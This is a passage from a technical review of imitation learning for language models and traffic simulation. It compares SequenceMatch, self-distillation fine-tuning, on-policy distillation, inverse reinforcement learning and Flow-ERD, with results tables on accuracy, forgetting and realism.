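| Log loss, with a penalty for repetition | 0.89 | 7.10 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 | 7.13 |

The model with the worst predictions generated the text most like the data. Its lead over the repetition penalty was within the margin of error, but that penalty wouldn't make sense in arithmetic, where correct answers often repeat digits. Adding the backspace without the new objective brought no improvement.

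SequenceMatch also did better than training with the log loss on arithmetic in different number bases, with 5,000 training questions. When the prompt already contained wrong digits, the model deleted them in all four published examples. The paper counts three of the final answers as correct, but one of them, 4417, should be 4407.

### Evidence for training on the student's own text

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which learns from demonstrations without a separate teacher model. The teacher is the model itself, given a demonstration for the question at hand. The student is the same model without the demonstration, and it trains on the teacher's probabilities for each token of the answers the student generates. On a tool-use task, giving the model the demonstration raised its accuracy from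 42% to 100%. The teacher therefore has information that the student lacks, which Shenfeld and colleagues give as a separate reason to train on-policy.

One experiment taught a 7-billion-parameter model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It included indirect questions that required the new facts without mentioning them, such as which countries needed international aid in 2025.

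| Method | Direct questions, all details correct (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 80 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| Correct article supplied with each question | 91 | 100 |

In another test, a reasoning model learned from medical answers that contained no reasoning. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised it to 43.7%. SDFT depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, SDFT did worse than fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model, but better by four points on a 7-billion-parameter model and by seven on a 14-billion-parameter model. It used about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning.

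The teacher explains only part of SDFT's gain. On the tool-use task, training on a fixed set of the teacher's answers beat ordinary fine-tuning but did worse than SDFT. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the same ranking on programming problems, where training on the teacher's saved answers also caused more forgetting. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), students learned to follow a safety prompt without seeing it, and the student trained on-policy scored about four points higher on an unrelated medical test than the one trained off-policy.

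### Evidence that the prefixes matter less

Piskorz and colleagues varied the prefixes, the direction of the divergence and the learning rate separately. Their student models had about a billion parameters and learned medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning from 8-billion-parameter teachers. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's prefixes and 73% with the teacher's.

The direction of the KL divergence made more difference. Accuracy was between 71% and 73% in every setting with KL(teacher‖student), but ranged from 35% to 72% with KL(student‖teacher). A two-token example shows why. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.001, both divergences raise the token's logit during training. With KL(teacher‖student), the size of the gradient is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.299. With KL(student‖teacher), the gradient is multiplied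 by the student's own probability and is only about 0.006, so the student can hardly learn tokens that it almost never produces.

Forgetting depended mostly on the learning rate. Regardless of who wrote the prefixes, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one.

This makes earlier results harder to interpret. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning forgets less than fine-tuning at similar performance on the new task, and that forgetting increases with the KL divergence from the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the reduced forgetting to on-policy data and finds that refreshing the data once per epoch can be enough. But reinforcement learning and fine-tuning also differ in their objectives and in the information they receive. A low learning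 rate also keeps a model close to the original, so that closeness may explain the reduced forgetting in both cases. The SDFT study tuned each baseline for the new task alone, which could have favoured settings that forget more.

On-policy training had one clear advantage in the controlled study. Students learned Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, and were then tested on a harder version with four numbers. Those trained on their own prefixes scored 10% to 15% higher than those trained off-policy, whichever divergence was used. The lead didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning, after which the off-policy students had the best final results.

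The teachers' answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, so errors had little room to compound. With answers of 622 tokens, on-policy distillation did best at the lower learning rate, but each setting had only one run.

### What the teacher passes on

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and measured how their other abilities changed. The table gives changes in percentage points from the original model, averaged over two training runs. "Other" covers seven tests of general knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

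| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: maths | Other | Qwen3-8B: maths | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | +9.79 | −4.50 | +16.00 | −2.83 |
| Reinforcement learning | +6.48 | +0.23 | +14.07 | +0.75 |
| On-policy distillation from the fine-tuned model | +2.21 | −2.72 | +13.02 | −4.14 |
| On-policy distillation from the reinforcement-learned model | +6.17 | −0.24 | +14.16 | +0.75 |
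| On-policy distillation from a larger untuned model (Qwen3-14B) | −0.76 | −1.29 | +0.24 | −1.05 |

All the distilled students learned from text they generated, but those with a fine-tuned teacher forgot much more than those whose teacher was trained with reinforcement learning. On Qwen3-8B, the student of the fine-tuned model forgot more than its teacher did. Fine-tuning produced the largest gains in mathematics on both models, so it remains a reasonable choice if the other abilities don't matter.

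Wang and colleagues tested whether students inherit a teacher's ability to handle harder problems. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems with up to 10 operations, then produced a teacher by training it further with reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14. The student acquired 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on those harder problems, but only 76% to 86% on problems with 15 to 17 operations.

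With larger models, distillation nearly matched the teachers on easier mathematics tests, but on competition problems the students scored 8.56 points below the original model and their reinforcement-learned teachers scored 11.43 below it. These losses partly reflect how the tests were chosen, because a test counted as unfamiliar only if at least one of those teachers kept 97% or less of the original score. A stronger outside teacher didn't have that problem, but its students still lost 2.96 points. Combining a better teacher with broader training data removed the loss. None of these experiments included supervised fine-tuning, so they show a limit of on-policy distillation but don't show that cloning does better.

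### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can score the student's text, which human authors can't do at scale, while inverse reinforcement learning needs only their finished texts. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues that inverse reinforcement learning also generalises better than cloning, partly because cloning's regret can grow with the square of the horizon. The regret argument is weaker for text than it seems, because cloning with log loss avoids quadratic growth under the right conditions.

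*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) heavily restricts the reward by describing each answer with eight numbers, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is. The method, PARED, is essentially GAIL with a discriminator that takes only these numbers as input. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original 3-billion-parameter model, excluding ties.

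| Training | 500 demonstrations (%) | 4,000 demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.9 | 79.0 |
| PARED | 64.6 | 72.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 65.5 | 85.8 |

PARED did better with few demonstrations and fine-tuning did better with many, but PARED also used ratings, which contain information that the demonstrations don't. Reinforcement learning on the ratings alone scored 72.4% in the larger experiment, as good as PARED without fine-tuning. This method wasn't tested in the experiment with 500 demonstrations, so the ratings may explain PARED's lead there. After fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations, however, optimising the ratings alone lowered the result to 73.8%, while PARED raised it to 85.8%, which is better evidence that the demonstrations contained something useful that fine-tuning had missed. The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts,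 so the study provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

Other methods constrain the discriminator less. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to reason about the difference between the expert's answers and the model's, and trains the model against that critic. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) describes SPIN, which pairs each demonstration with the model's own continuation and trains the model to prefer the demonstration.

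### Traffic that reacts to itself

A traffic simulator also conditions on its own output, because the positions it predicts for cars, cyclists and pedestrians become the input for its next prediction. *Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model by cloning recorded traffic. The model plans two seconds of movement, carries out the first half-second and then replans, so it is soon planning from situations that its own earlier actions produced.

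The second stage runs the simulator and compares two seconds of its movement with the plan that a frozen copy of the cloned model would make from the recorded start. In effect, the cloned model is the teacher, used where its input is still real data. The objective approximates

KL(learner‖data) − w · (entropy of the learner's runs)

Minimising it is the same as matching the data distribution raised to the power β = 1/(1 + w) and rescaled. If 90% of recorded cars go straight and 10% turn, β = 0.5 changes the target to 75% and 25%, which makes the learner less likely to drop the rarer behaviour.

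The table shows results on held-out scenes from the Waymo driving dataset. Realism measures how closely simulated traffic matches what happened next in the recording, and diversity is the average distance between separate runs of the same scene.

| Model | Realism | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned model | 0.7836 | 0.1858 |
| Cloned model, retrained on its own runs that stayed near the recording | 0.7856 | 0.1639 |
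| Flow-ERD, β = 1 | 0.7876 | 0.1684 |
| Flow-ERD, β = 0.99 | 0.7869 | 0.1828 |

Training the model on its own runs made the traffic more realistic but less varied, and the entropy term restored most of the variety. With β = 0.99, the target in the turning example is still only 10.2%, so the term probably works more by counteracting the loss of rare behaviour during training than by changing the target. The added variety was mostly valid driving. When Hwang and colleagues lowered β from 1 to 0.98, 94% of the increase in variety remained after they excluded vehicles that collided or strayed onto or off the road.

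On the official test scenes, Flow-ERD ranked first for realism with 0.7878, ahead of a GAIL-based simulator with 0.7864. Flow-ERD's cloned model scored 0.7845 before any practice.
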